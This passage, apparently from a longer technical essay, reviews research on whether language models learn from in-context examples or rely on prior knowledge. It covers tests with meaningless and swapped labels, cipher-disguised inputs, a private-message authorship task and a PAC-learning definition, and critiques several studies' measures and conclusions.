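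In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), researchers copied a model's internal state from a prompt with the labels "positive" and "negative" into one with "good" and "bad". The task carried over in 95% to 100% of cases in both directions. With "+" and "-" it carried over in only 25% to 55%, so the task and its labels are not fully separate. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports a similar division. The general type of answer transferred every time, while the particular pairing of input and answer transferred 62% of the time, and less often when the prior favoured another answer.

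### Three explanations, tested on one model family

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, turned this dispute into three hypotheses:

- **Task selection:** the model picks a known task from those it met in training.
- **Meta-learning:** training gave the model a general learning procedure, which it applies to the demonstrations.
- **Structured task selection:** the model combines known tasks into a new one, such as "judge the sentiment, then replace the word".

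One study tested whether LLaMA-2 models only select from tasks they already know, using customer reviews, film reviews and news topics. It replaced the labels with fragments of dummy Latin text, so that "positive" became "por" and "negative" became "Ne". The 70B model scored near chance with few demonstrations, but with more its F1 score soon passed 0.8 and matched the score with ordinary labels on film reviews and news. The 7B model also scored well above chance with 32 demonstrations. A model that could only select known tasks should have failed, because the training data almost certainly did not use "por" to mean "positive".

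An experiment offered as evidence against meta-learning kept the usual labels but turned the inputs into nonsense text by a fixed rule. The reasoning was that a general learning procedure should handle nonsense inputs as well as it handles meaningless labels. The 70B model scored at or below the level of guessing, however many demonstrations it was given. Logistic regression on word counts, trained on the same examples, reached an F1 of about 0.50, where guessing gives 0.41.

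Li and colleagues conclude that the meta-learning hypothesis is wrong, but their test only rules out a learner that works equally well on any input. A model might have a real learning procedure that relies on the meanings of words, which nonsense lacks. The classifier also did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that there was little to learn from so few examples. Ciphers offer a fairer test, because they disguise the words but leave a text that the model could in principle decode.

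For the third hypothesis, they isolated the relabelling step. The prompt listed pairs such as "positive" and "bar", and the model only had to look up the replacement for a label word that had already appeared. They tried 500 random sets of replacement words with the 70B model and 32 demonstrations. Sets that were easy to look up also tended to give better scores on the real reviews or news, but the correlations were modest, at 0.32 to 0.42, and explain 10% to 18% of the variation. Some replacement words may also be awkward for the model to produce, which would lower both scores even if the model were not combining tasks.

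The model looked up familiar replacements for labels more accurately than random ones. With 14 classes of encyclopedia entry, its F1 was 59.8% for random replacements, 95.8% for synonyms and 84.5% for antonyms. Li and colleagues then chained synonyms together until the links looked arbitrary, so that "positive" led to "tang" and "negative" to "or". The model still scored above 90% on sentiment labels, though its scores fell as the chains grew longer.

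They conclude in favour of structured task selection, but admit that their formal treatment is "a bit more vibes-based than we would have liked" and that they tested only one family of models. A more serious problem is that chains of synonyms can connect almost any two words, so nearly any relabelling counts as a combination of known tasks. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with relabelling experiments, but it does predict that a model will fail when the task requires it to distinguish inputs in a way it did not learn in training.

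### How much a model has to learn

With two labels, the assignment is one bit of information, namely whether "1" means praise or complaint. Because the tester redraws the assignment, the model can get this bit only from the prompt. If a model knew the task was sentiment and judged reviews with 90% accuracy, one demonstration would almost be enough to learn the assignment. The model would read the assignment correctly 90% of the time and answer 82% of queries correctly, which includes the cases where it misreads the assignment and also misjudges the query, since those two mistakes together produce the right label. After three demonstrations, it would answer 88% of queries correctly.

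Real models needed many more demonstrations, which suggests that they have to work out more than which label goes with which class. Without a template, the labels could refer to sentiment, but also to the length of the review or the type of film. Suppose a model considered 1,000 such distinctions equally likely. Each allows two ways of assigning the labels, so there are 2,000 possible rules, and picking one takes about 11 bits. A two-way label carries at most one bit, so the model would need at least 11 demonstrations, or about 21 if one label in ten were wrong. The true number should be lower, because film reviews make sentiment a likely candidate from the start. By the same reasoning, a distinction that is harder to guess, such as whether one sentence follows from another, would need more examples.

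The number of possible label assignments also grows quickly with the number of classes. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four classes (4.6 bits) and about 87 billion ways to assign 14 labels to 14 classes (36 bits). This fits Li and colleagues' lookup test, where the 70B model averaged 93.8% with four classes of news and 59.8% with 14 classes of encyclopedia entry. It also fits *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising. With two classes, performance with meaningless labels caught up with performance with the original labels as examples were added, but with more classes it stayed well below at every prompt length.

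A model that succeeds with "0" and "1" on film reviews has therefore picked out sentiment from the distinctions it already knew and learned which label goes with positive reviews. The insurer's staff need more from a model. Their labels, "class 4" and "class 7", are just as meaningless, but the house rule that separates the letters may not match any distinction the model learned in training.

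## Experiments that swap the labels

When labels are meaningless, a model can't use its prior to decide which label goes with praise, but when they are swapped, a model that relies on its prior gives the wrong answer. Swapping therefore separates in-context learning from prior knowledge more clearly than any other label test, because an answer can match the model's training or the prompt, but not both.

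Swapped labels are also as consistent as the usual ones. Unlike random labels, they give a model that can learn a rule from input-label pairs as much evidence as an ordinary test does.

### Reading the scores

Researchers score answers to swapped prompts in two ways, which give the same number opposite meanings. Many score against the original labels, so a model that follows the swap perfectly gets nearly every answer wrong. On a two-class task, accuracy well above 50% then means that the model mostly kept to its prior, and accuracy well below 50% means that it mostly followed the demonstrations. Others score against the swapped labels, so a high score means that the model followed the demonstrations.

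A score below 50% against the original answers can have causes other than learning the swapped labels. A model may give an answer that isn't one of the labels, which counts as wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, small models sometimes tried to answer a question when the task was to label two questions as duplicates or not. A model may also copy a label from the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* found that models tend to repeat a label that every demonstration shares, so a swapped-label test needs both labels in the prompt, in roughly equal numbers.

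Scores near 50% are the hardest to interpret. The model may be answering at random, or it may follow the swapped rule on half the queries and the usual rule on the rest. It may also follow the swapped rule on every query in half the draws and ignore it in the others, which an average over draws would hide.

### Model size

The best-known swapping experiment is in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a 2023 study by a team mostly at Google. It tested five model families from 2020 to 2022: GPT-3, InstructGPT (OpenAI's models further trained to follow instructions), Codex (its models for writing code), Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM (an instruction-tuned version of PaLM). The seven tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying the sentiment of financial news, detecting hate speech, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, identifying duplicate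 questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying question types. The team left question types out of the swapping experiment because that task has six classes.

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, so 32 in a two-class task, and the team used 100 test items per dataset. They swapped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and scored the model's answers against the original labels. Swapping half the labels is the same as using random labels, so one curve covers the ordinary test, random labels and a complete swap.

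The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped. If it had always followed the swapped rule while misjudging the same items as before, it would have scored 9.7%, because only its mistakes would match the original answers. It would score 22.5% by following the swapped rule on about 84% of items and the usual rule on the rest. Small models' accuracy hardly changed and often stayed above 50% even when every label was swapped.

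The team concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with size. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, doesn't fit this conclusion. Its accuracy fell only to about 50%, although it has 175 billion weights, nearly three times as many as the middle-sized PaLM. The team classed it as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes the conclusion partly circular. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the team assumed their order. Davinci also did no better than guessing on two of the six tasks with correct labels, so those tasks can't show whether it learned the swapped labels. Differences in training probably explain part of what the team attributed to size.

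Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used 16 demonstrations and five two-class tasks. As more labels were wrong, the smaller models' accuracy stayed flat and rarely fell below chance, while the larger models' accuracy dropped much more. These results are better evidence for an effect of size because the models come from closely related families with published sizes.

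They also offered an explanation based on two simplified settings. In one, a single-layer network learns linear regression from examples, and the rank of a matrix inside it (roughly, how many independent input directions it can use) represents model size. They proved that the best network of rank r uses only the r directions in which the inputs vary most. A larger network also uses the weaker directions, and takes in more noise with them. On this account, larger models follow swapped labels because wrong labels affect them more.

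The explanation fits random labels better than swapped ones. Noise unrelated to the right answers can push accuracy towards 50% but not far below it, so text-davinci-002 must have picked up a consistent reversal to score 22.5%. The two teams also disagree about whether following swapped labels is desirable. Shi and colleagues treat it as a lack of robustness, while the Google team describes the ability to learn arbitrary labels as "true symbolic reasoning".

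Larger models presumably have stronger priors about sentiment, which should make them less likely to follow swapped labels. If they nevertheless follow the swap more readily, they must give the demonstrations more weight. That agrees with the results for meaningless labels, where larger models also learned more from the demonstrations.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, usually with ordinary words as the labels. Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of this training because each Flan-PaLM model is the PaLM model of the same size after instruction tuning. The Google team found that the training had opposite effects on two kinds of prompt.

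Instruction tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. It scored 28 points higher than PaLM-8B on film reviews but 23 points lower on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. When the labels were swapped, instruction tuning made the models follow the demonstrations less closely. No Flan-PaLM model fell below chance even when every label was wrong, whereas PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

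A model can therefore become better at learning a rule where its prior is neutral and worse at learning one that contradicts its prior. The team's explanation is that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of prior knowledge and the learning of new mappings, but strengthens the first more. Alternatively, the tuned models may treat the usual meaning of a word like "positive" as part of the instructions.

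*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports the idea that the kind of labels used in training matters. In symbol tuning, researchers replace the labels in a model's training tasks with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn what they mean from the examples. Symbol-tuned models of every size followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones, although symbol tuning included no swapped labels.

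Some instruction-tuned models still follow swapped labels. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 did so on most items. Shi and colleagues found that large chat versions of Llama also followed swapped labels, though the effect was similar or stronger in the base versions.

### Predictions that level off

Thirty-two demonstrations may be too few to overcome a strong prior. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA and Falcon models from 2023 as many swapped demonstrations as would fit in the context window. They marked the answers against the swapped labels, so accuracy above chance means a model followed the demonstrations. Accuracy rose significantly above chance, even for some models with only 7 billion weights, so they dispute the Google team's claim that small models don't change their predictions. The two results are compatible if small models need more examples, since Kossen and colleagues used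 up to about four times as many.

However, the models were much less certain of swapped answers than of ordinary ones. Kossen and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly, reaching 0.69 for two labels and 1.39 for four. The table shows how much higher the entropy was with swapped labels than with the usual ones at the longest prompts.

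| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Financial news | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

On film reviews with swapped labels, LLaMA-2 7B's entropy was therefore at least 0.52, the entropy of a 79% to 21% split between the two labels. LLaMA-2 70B's could have been as low as 0.17, the entropy of a 96% to 4% split. The last two columns are a harder test, because those tasks have three and four classes, and Kossen and colleagues replaced every label with the next one in a list. For example, they labelled sports articles "business" and business articles "science and technology".

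The low numbers for subjective and objective sentences match a result that the Google team could not explain. On that task, models of every size lost accuracy as more labels were wrong, even small models that ignored the swap on other tasks. The simplest explanation is that models have a weaker prior about which sentences count as "subjective" than about which reviews count as "positive", so fewer examples can outweigh it.

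Entropy and log-likelihood also stopped improving as the prompts grew. From this Kossen and colleagues concluded that what a model learns about labels in training has a lasting effect that examples in the prompt can't overcome. That would rule out an ideal Bayesian learner. With the prior in the earlier worked example, such a learner would change its answer after only four swapped reviews and would soon be as sure of the new rule as of the old one. It is harder to rule out a learner that gives each further example less weight, as Bigelow and colleagues found for personality questions, because its progress could look like a plateau within 140 examples and still continue. The models' input limits prevented a longer test, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts beyond 140 examples.

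Kossen and colleagues tried starting the prompt with one of three instructions, telling the model that "negative" meant "positive" and the reverse, to ignore all prior knowledge, or to flip the meaning of all answers. Some of these improved results when there were few demonstrations, most clearly for LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B on film reviews, but they had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2 70B. With many demonstrations, none of them helped, and performance levelled off at the same point as without them. In some cases it dipped after the early gain, as if the instruction lost its influence as the examples accumulated.

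They also changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts had N correctly labelled examples followed by N swapped ones, others had the swapped ones first, and others alternated the two. Each prompt had equal numbers of both kinds, so a learner that weighed all examples equally would make the same predictions in all three cases. The models favoured whichever rule came later. Like other order effects, this is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian learner that assumes a single rule for the whole prompt.

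A longer prompt did not solve the problem for a newer model. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the model reads a series of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. They reversed the answers, so "No" meant the path returned to the start. They gave Gemma-2 27B, a model from 2024, between 3 and 150 labelled examples. When it could learn only from the prompt, the model did worse than guessing at first and continued to have severe difficulty. Fine-tuning on the same examples worked much better. The model could therefore represent the reversed rule but had difficulty learning it from the prompt.

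*In-Context Fixation* cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) as showing that many examples can overcome biases, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites it as showing that smaller models have trouble even with hundreds of examples. Both readings could be right if the number of examples needed depends on the size of the model.

### A measure that can only be zero

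*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, by Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar of Boston University, makes the strongest claim that small models can't follow swapped labels. In the 2025 experiment, Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification tasks. The prompts had one, two, four or eight demonstrations, and Krishna Kumar averaged the results over five draws. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task, which the paper treats as proof that these models can't learn a reversed rule.

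The rate follows from its definition and would be zero for any model. Write $y^*$ for the true label of a query, $\phi(y^*)$ for the label that the swap puts in its place, and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. The definition is

$$\text{override rate} = P\left[f(x) = y^* \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = \phi(y^*)\right]$$

A single answer can meet both conditions only if $y^* = \phi(y^*)$, which means that the swap left the label unchanged. But the swap changes every label, since it exchanges the labels in two-class tasks and moves each label on to the next in tasks with three or four classes. For a favourable review, the answer would have to be both "POS" and "NEG". A model would score zero whether it ignored the swap or followed it perfectly, so the zeros give no information about the models.

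The abstract describes the rate as "correctness under flipped semantics", which sounds like the share of answers that match the swapped label. That share is a more useful measure, and the paper reports it separately as "prompt alignment". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight swapped demonstrations, it was 52.6% on the SST-2 film reviews and 51.6% on the IMDB ones, about what guessing would give. With no demonstrations, the model had classified more than 90% of the reviews in each set correctly, so the swapped examples had a large effect.

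These scores near chance may come from two opposing influences rather than from guessing. In the three small base models they tested, Gao and Gao found that the demonstrations and the ordinary meanings of the label words had about equally strong effects, so the models showed almost no preference between the labels when the two influences conflicted.

Krishna Kumar's detailed results on SST-2 give a more varied picture than the headline. These are accuracies against the original labels, so a score below 50% means that the model mostly followed the swap:

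| Model | No examples | 1 swapped | 2 swapped | 4 swapped | 8 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 63.8% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
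| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

After eight examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B matched the swapped label on 62.6% of reviews, so it had begun to follow the reversed rule. Every model's accuracy on the original labels was still falling between four and eight examples, where the experiment stopped. Some of the others would probably have fallen below 50% with 16 or 32 examples. Gemma 3 4B strongly resisted the swap and kept 81.6% accuracy.

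The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed in the same direction as PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Averaged over the eight tasks, accuracy against the original labels after eight swapped examples was 47.2% for the base version and 52.8% for the tuned one. The difference is small, and the base version scored higher on two tasks.

Gemma 3 1B's results are a clear case of task recognition. Without examples, it did no better than guessing on film reviews. One example with the wrong label raised its accuracy to 84.0%, more than the 77.7% it reached after one example with the correct label. The wrong label can't have taught it how to label reviews correctly, so the example must have helped in some other way, for instance by showing it what an answer looks like, and the model then relied on what it already knew about reviews. The same thing happened with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on duplicate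 questions, where accuracy rose from 40.6% with no examples to 71.6% with eight wrongly labelled ones.

Some low scores in the paper should not count as evidence that a model followed the swap. Base Llama 3.1 8B fell to 34.6% on hate speech after eight swapped examples, but it had scored only 40.5% without any. On tasks with more than two classes, a wrong answer is not always the swapped label. On news topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the original label 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8% of the time, so about 35% of its answers were neither. The shifted label appeared less often than the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop in accuracy was mostly confusion.

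The prompts also contained an instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as "POS" or "NEG", which stayed the same when the labels were swapped. The instruction therefore supported the usual rule and contradicted the examples. A model that then answers "POS" to a favourable review is following the instruction, as its developers may have trained it to do. The results would be easier to interpret without the instruction, as in Kossen and colleagues' main experiment.

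### Gains in very small models

A 2025 experiment on even smaller models seems to show the opposite. Wang and colleagues also gave swapped labels to their seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on the same 16 tasks, and scored the answers against the swapped labels. All seven scored higher with examples than without, and the improvement grew with the number of examples. Mamba2 and Zamba2 had gained little from correctly labelled examples but gained clearly from swapped ones, though the transformers gained the most.

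Wang and colleagues conclude that all the models can learn unseen associations from the prompt, but a model can gain on their measure without learning any. Suppose a model already knows the usual rule and classifies 75% of items correctly without examples. It starts at 25% when the swapped labels count as correct, and would rise to 50% if the examples merely confused it into guessing. A 25-point gain could therefore mean only that the model has lost its prior. This may partly explain why Mamba2 and Zamba2 did better here than with correct labels, where confusion would have lowered their scores.

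The final scores, unlike the gains alone, would show whether a model rose above chance. The growth with the number of examples is consistent with learning, but it would also occur if each extra contradictory example weakened the prior a little more. Wang and colleagues' evidence therefore shows that swapped labels affect even models of this size, as *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* also found for Gemma 3 1B.

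### When a model fails to follow the swap

A model that keeps to the usual labels may still be able to learn a mapping when its prior doesn't conflict with the examples. The Google team compared prompts that used "foo" and "bar" as labels with prompts that used swapped labels, and scored the swapped prompts against the swapped labels. Models almost always did better with "foo" and "bar". The largest difference was 74 points, for text-curie-001, a middle-sized InstructGPT model, on film reviews. In another of the team's experiments, the same model easily learned which word went with praise when the words were new to it in that role, scoring 94% on film reviews with "foo" and "bar". That would put its score with swapped labels at about 20%.

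Small models also did much worse than large ones with "foo" and "bar". On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B were near chance and only PaLM-540B did well. A small model may therefore fail a swapping test because it can't learn from the pairs, because its prior is too strong, or both. Testing the same model on the same task with meaningless labels helps to separate these causes. If it succeeds with those labels and fails with swapped ones, its prior is the obstacle. Kossen and colleagues used the letters "A" and "B" as such a check and found that models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse, which suggests that the letters carried no strong prior.

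Nearly all the claims about model size come from models released between 2020 and 2025, the largest of which was PaLM-540B, from 2022. Published swapped-label results for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and the older results aren't enough to predict how these models would behave. Their greater capability should make them more responsive to the examples, but they have also been trained extensively to follow instructions, which made PaLM less responsive. Many can also reason in writing before they answer, which could let them detect that the labels are reversed and write out the new rule. The experiments described here mostly took the model's immediate answer.

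A model's success with swapped labels is also limited evidence that it learned the task from the examples, because it may judge each review as it always would and then give the opposite label. Bornschein and colleagues say that in their path task, the model could already work out whether a path returned to its start and needed the examples only to learn that the answers were inverted.

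## Tests with disguised inputs and unseen tasks

The main objection to tests with meaningless labels is that the inputs stay readable, so a model can still recognise a film review and guess that the task is about sentiment. Researchers have tried to address this by disguising the inputs or by using tasks that the training data can't have contained.

### Putting the inputs into code

In *ICL Ciphers*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) kept the labels and replaced some of the words in every input with unrelated words. In one condition, the replacements followed a substitution cipher, a fixed one-to-one code in which a word always had the same substitute. In the other, they picked a new substitute at random each time the word appeared. A model can learn a fixed code from the prompt, but random replacements have no pattern to learn, so they used the difference in accuracy between the two conditions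 as a measure of learning.

One of their film reviews reads "been sent back to the tailor for some major alterations", and its label is "negative". They treat it as follows:

1. Choose which part of the model's vocabulary to disguise. In this review "been", "the" and "for" stay the same and the other seven words change.
2. Sort the vocabulary into ten groups by how common each word is on Wikipedia, and give each chosen word a substitute from its own group.
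3. Replace the words. The review becomes "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody".
4. Apply the same code to the other demonstrations and the query, so that "major" is always "Venezuela" and "to" is always "Swift".
5. Build the comparison prompt by disguising the same words with random substitutes, so that "major" might be "Venezuela" in one review and "Moody" in the next.

The code only swaps the disguised words with each other, so "Venezuela" in the coded text never means the country, and anyone with the key could recover the original. The code works on tokens, so it can also change part of a word, as when "nolan" becomes "implementedolan".

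Replacements are matched by frequency because models generally handle common words better than rare ones. If "major" were replaced by an obscure fragment, accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Fang and colleagues define the random replacements as a uniform draw from all the disguised words. Unless these were also matched by frequency, they would tend to be rarer than the words they replaced, which would cause part of the gap.

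Fang and colleagues look for demonstrations that contain the query's disguised words, because the model can't learn what "steak" stands for if "steak" appears only in the query. One of their queries has 11 different disguised tokens, so with 20 demonstrations, 11 would each contain one of these tokens and the other nine would be random. When a query has more disguised tokens than there are demonstrations, they pick some of the tokens at random and find one demonstration for each. Choosing all the demonstrations at random gave similar trends but less stable results.

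They coded 60% of the vocabulary for Amazon reviews, where the task is again to tell praise from complaint, but only 10% for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to. The table gives accuracies for the base versions of two Llama 3.1 models, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and model | Examples | Random replacement | Fixed code | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
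| Amazon, 8B | 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| Amazon, 8B | 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |
| Amazon, 70B | 20 | 77.7% | 82.0% | 4.3 |
| Amazon, 70B | 50 | 82.0% | 85.7% | 3.7 |
| WinoGrande, 8B | 20 | 53.7% | 55.5% | 1.8 |
| WinoGrande, 8B | 50 | 54.3% | 55.5% | 1.2 |
| WinoGrande, 70B | 20 | 70.1% | 71.4% | 1.3 |
| WinoGrande, 70B | 50 | 67.4% | 70.8% | 3.4 |

The average gap across all four datasets and six prompt lengths from 5 to 50 examples was 3.4 points for the 8B model and 3.1 for the 70B model. This is surprising because larger models learned more from the prompt in the tests with meaningless labels. The 70B model may make better use of the words that remain readable. On Amazon reviews it scored 77.7% even with random replacement, which left less room for the code to improve its score.

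The gains were fairly consistent across models. Fang and colleagues compared four base models on four datasets with 20 examples, and the fixed code did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in two. Their significance tests don't help much with the smallest gains. For example, they report a p-value that rounds to zero for OLMo-7B's gain of 0.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. That gain is about six answers in 3,000. Even if six answers had improved and none had got worse, the p-value would be about 0.03.

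### Using a code without breaking it

The gap is good evidence that the models learn something from the prompt, but it isn't good evidence that they decipher the code. Write $h$ for the rule that labels ordinary reviews and $c$ for the code. The right rule for a coded review $x'$ is

$$g(x') = h(c^{-1}(x'))$$

which means undoing the code and then judging the review. A model could do exactly that. It could also learn $g$ directly, by picking up which coded words tend to occur in favourable reviews.

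The Nolan review calls him "inventive", which the code replaces with "steak". The demonstrations should include another review containing "steak", and that review is probably labeled "positive", since critics mostly use "inventive" as praise. A model can learn that "steak" goes with "positive" and give the right answer without connecting "steak" with inventiveness.

A simple classifier that only counts words, with no prior knowledge of English, would do exactly as well on coded reviews as on the originals, because a one-to-one code only renames the words it counts. With random replacement, it could not use any of the disguised words. So a learner would do better on coded reviews than on randomly replaced ones even without detecting the code.

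By a rough calculation, this effect could be large enough to explain the gap. Suppose 80% of the reviews that contain a telling word such as "inventive" are favourable. A model that copies the label of a demonstration sharing that word is right when the two reviews have the same label, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, 18 points better than guessing. If 40% of queries contained such a word and the model would otherwise have to guess their labels, accuracy with the fixed code would rise by about 7 points. The average gap for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews was 7.1 points. Fang and colleagues choose demonstrations in a way that makes this shortcut easier, since nearly every query shares coded words with some of them.

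WinoGrande is a useful comparison because the shortcut doesn't work there. One item says that Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases, and the model has to choose between the two names. The answer is "(1)" or "(2)", and no word in the sentence makes either number more likely. The gaps on WinoGrande were close to zero, as expected if most of the gain on reviews came from cues. However, the 8B model was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and with only a tenth of the vocabulary coded there wasn't much to decipher. Near-zero gaps would be likely under those conditions whatever the model was doing on reviews.

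HellaSwag provides the strongest case for real deciphering. Its answers are also option numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.8% with random replacement to 62.3% with the fixed code, the largest gain of any model with 20 examples. But a fixed code also preserves repetition within a question. In one item, a man sits at a piano and the right ending has him playing the piano. The fixed code turns both mentions of "piano" into "titled", so the model can match the ending to the question without knowing what either word means. Random replacement removes this match.

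Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of deciphering inside Llama 3.1 8B, using the logit lens, a technique that reads a next-word prediction from each layer of the network. They disguised 30 common words and measured, just before each one, whether the model gave a higher probability to the original word or its substitute. With more examples, the model came to give the substitute the higher probability, but random replacements produced no such trend. This shows that the model learned something about the substitutes, but it may have raised their probability only because they kept appearing in the prompt. Measuring the probability of the same substitutes in places where they did not belong would test that explanation.

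They accept that it may be impossible to separate learning perfectly from prior knowledge, since any learning from text relies on knowing the language. They also argue that small gaps don't imply weak learning, because the code makes every task harder. That's reasonable, but it means that the size of the gap doesn't measure what share of an ordinary few-shot score comes from learning.

### Two people's private messages

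A task that can't have been in the training data doesn't need to be disguised. Kossen and colleagues built such a task from the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service. They discarded 42 that were of little use, such as links and missed-call notices, which left 58 messages from one person and 51 from the other. They cut every message to at most 200 characters, and the median length was 68. The model saw messages labelled by sender and had to say who wrote the next one.

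The messages are mundane, such as "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" from one author and "The vacation is 16 days!" from the other. A model may have learned in training that people differ in punctuation, enthusiasm and subject matter, but these messages were private, so it has to learn from the labelled examples how each of the two authors writes.

Every model that Kossen and colleagues tested, except the small Falcon 7B Instruct, did better than guessing. Accuracy and log-likelihood both rose with the number of examples, and the larger LLaMA-2 models did better than the smaller ones. These results are some of the clearest evidence that models can learn a new mapping from labelled pairs. The test is also the closest published one to the case of the insurer with an unpublished rule for sorting letters, although guessing the author of a message may draw on more general knowledge than sorting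 letters by such a rule would.

The experiment is small, though. Kossen and colleagues averaged over 500 random sets of messages, all drawn from the same 109. Repeating the test with new selections and orders reduces the influence of any one prompt but adds no new messages or writers. An accuracy near 50% measured on 109 messages has a standard error of almost five points. The result also depends on how different these two people's styles are, and another pair might be much harder or easier to tell apart.

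They did not publish the full set of messages, partly for privacy and partly because future models might train on them. This keeps the test new, but other researchers can repeat it only with their own messages.

### Learning by definition

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, approached the question by starting from a formal definition of learning. The definition comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner $f$ sees examples of an unknown rule, drawn from some distribution $P$. It has learned the rule if its error on a new set of examples $E$ is very likely to be small:

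$$\Pr\left[\,\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error it may make and $\delta$ the chance that it fails to keep within that limit, both less than one half. In de Wynter's version the new examples may come from any distribution $Q$, including one that differs from $P$. This is stricter than the usual version, in which the examples and the test items come from the same distribution.

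The definition places no conditions on how the learner works, so the learner doesn't have to change its weights. A language model together with its prompt is a function that takes labelled examples and a new input and returns a label, so it can count as a learner. De Wynter therefore claims that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. The argument shows that the definition applies to language models, but experiments are needed to measure how well a given model meets it.

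For few-shot tests, the definition needs a second condition. A model that can already judge film reviews has a small error, so it would satisfy the inequality without using the demonstrations. Standard PAC theory rules this out by requiring the learner to succeed with every rule in some class, such as both the usual sentiment labels and the swapped ones. Wies and colleagues also used a PAC framework to prove their guarantee for identifying trained tasks.

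### Nine tasks with artificial strings

To limit help from prior knowledge, de Wynter used tasks whose inputs are strings of arbitrary symbols, grids or sequences of moves. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with 0 to 100 examples, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. In the parity task, for example, the model must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the right rule would score about 95%, and a much higher score would suggest it had memorised answers.

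The table shows the average over models, with the best combination of prompt and number of examples. The last column shows the best of three conventional methods: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. De Wynter did not run these on the last four tasks.

| Task | Average of the models | Best model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
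| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is this vending machine balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Does this path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 93% | – |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77% | 83% | – |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | 70% | – |
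| What is the vending machine balance? | 16% | 20% | – |

The first eight tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Accuracy improved with more examples, usually peaking at 50 to 100, far more than a typical few-shot test uses. The conventional methods had a training set of 2,000 examples, so they are not directly comparable.

Most of these figures don't isolate learning from examples, because most of the prompts also described the task. Some spelled out the formal rules, and others asked the model to work through the problem in steps. Only one kind of prompt consisted of examples alone, and it worked best on just one task, joining parts of a maze path. Its average accuracy there rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The 9% is far below chance because de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, so much of the improvement probably came from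 learning the answer format. Only the remaining rise, from about 50% to 77%, suggests that the models learned something about the maze task.

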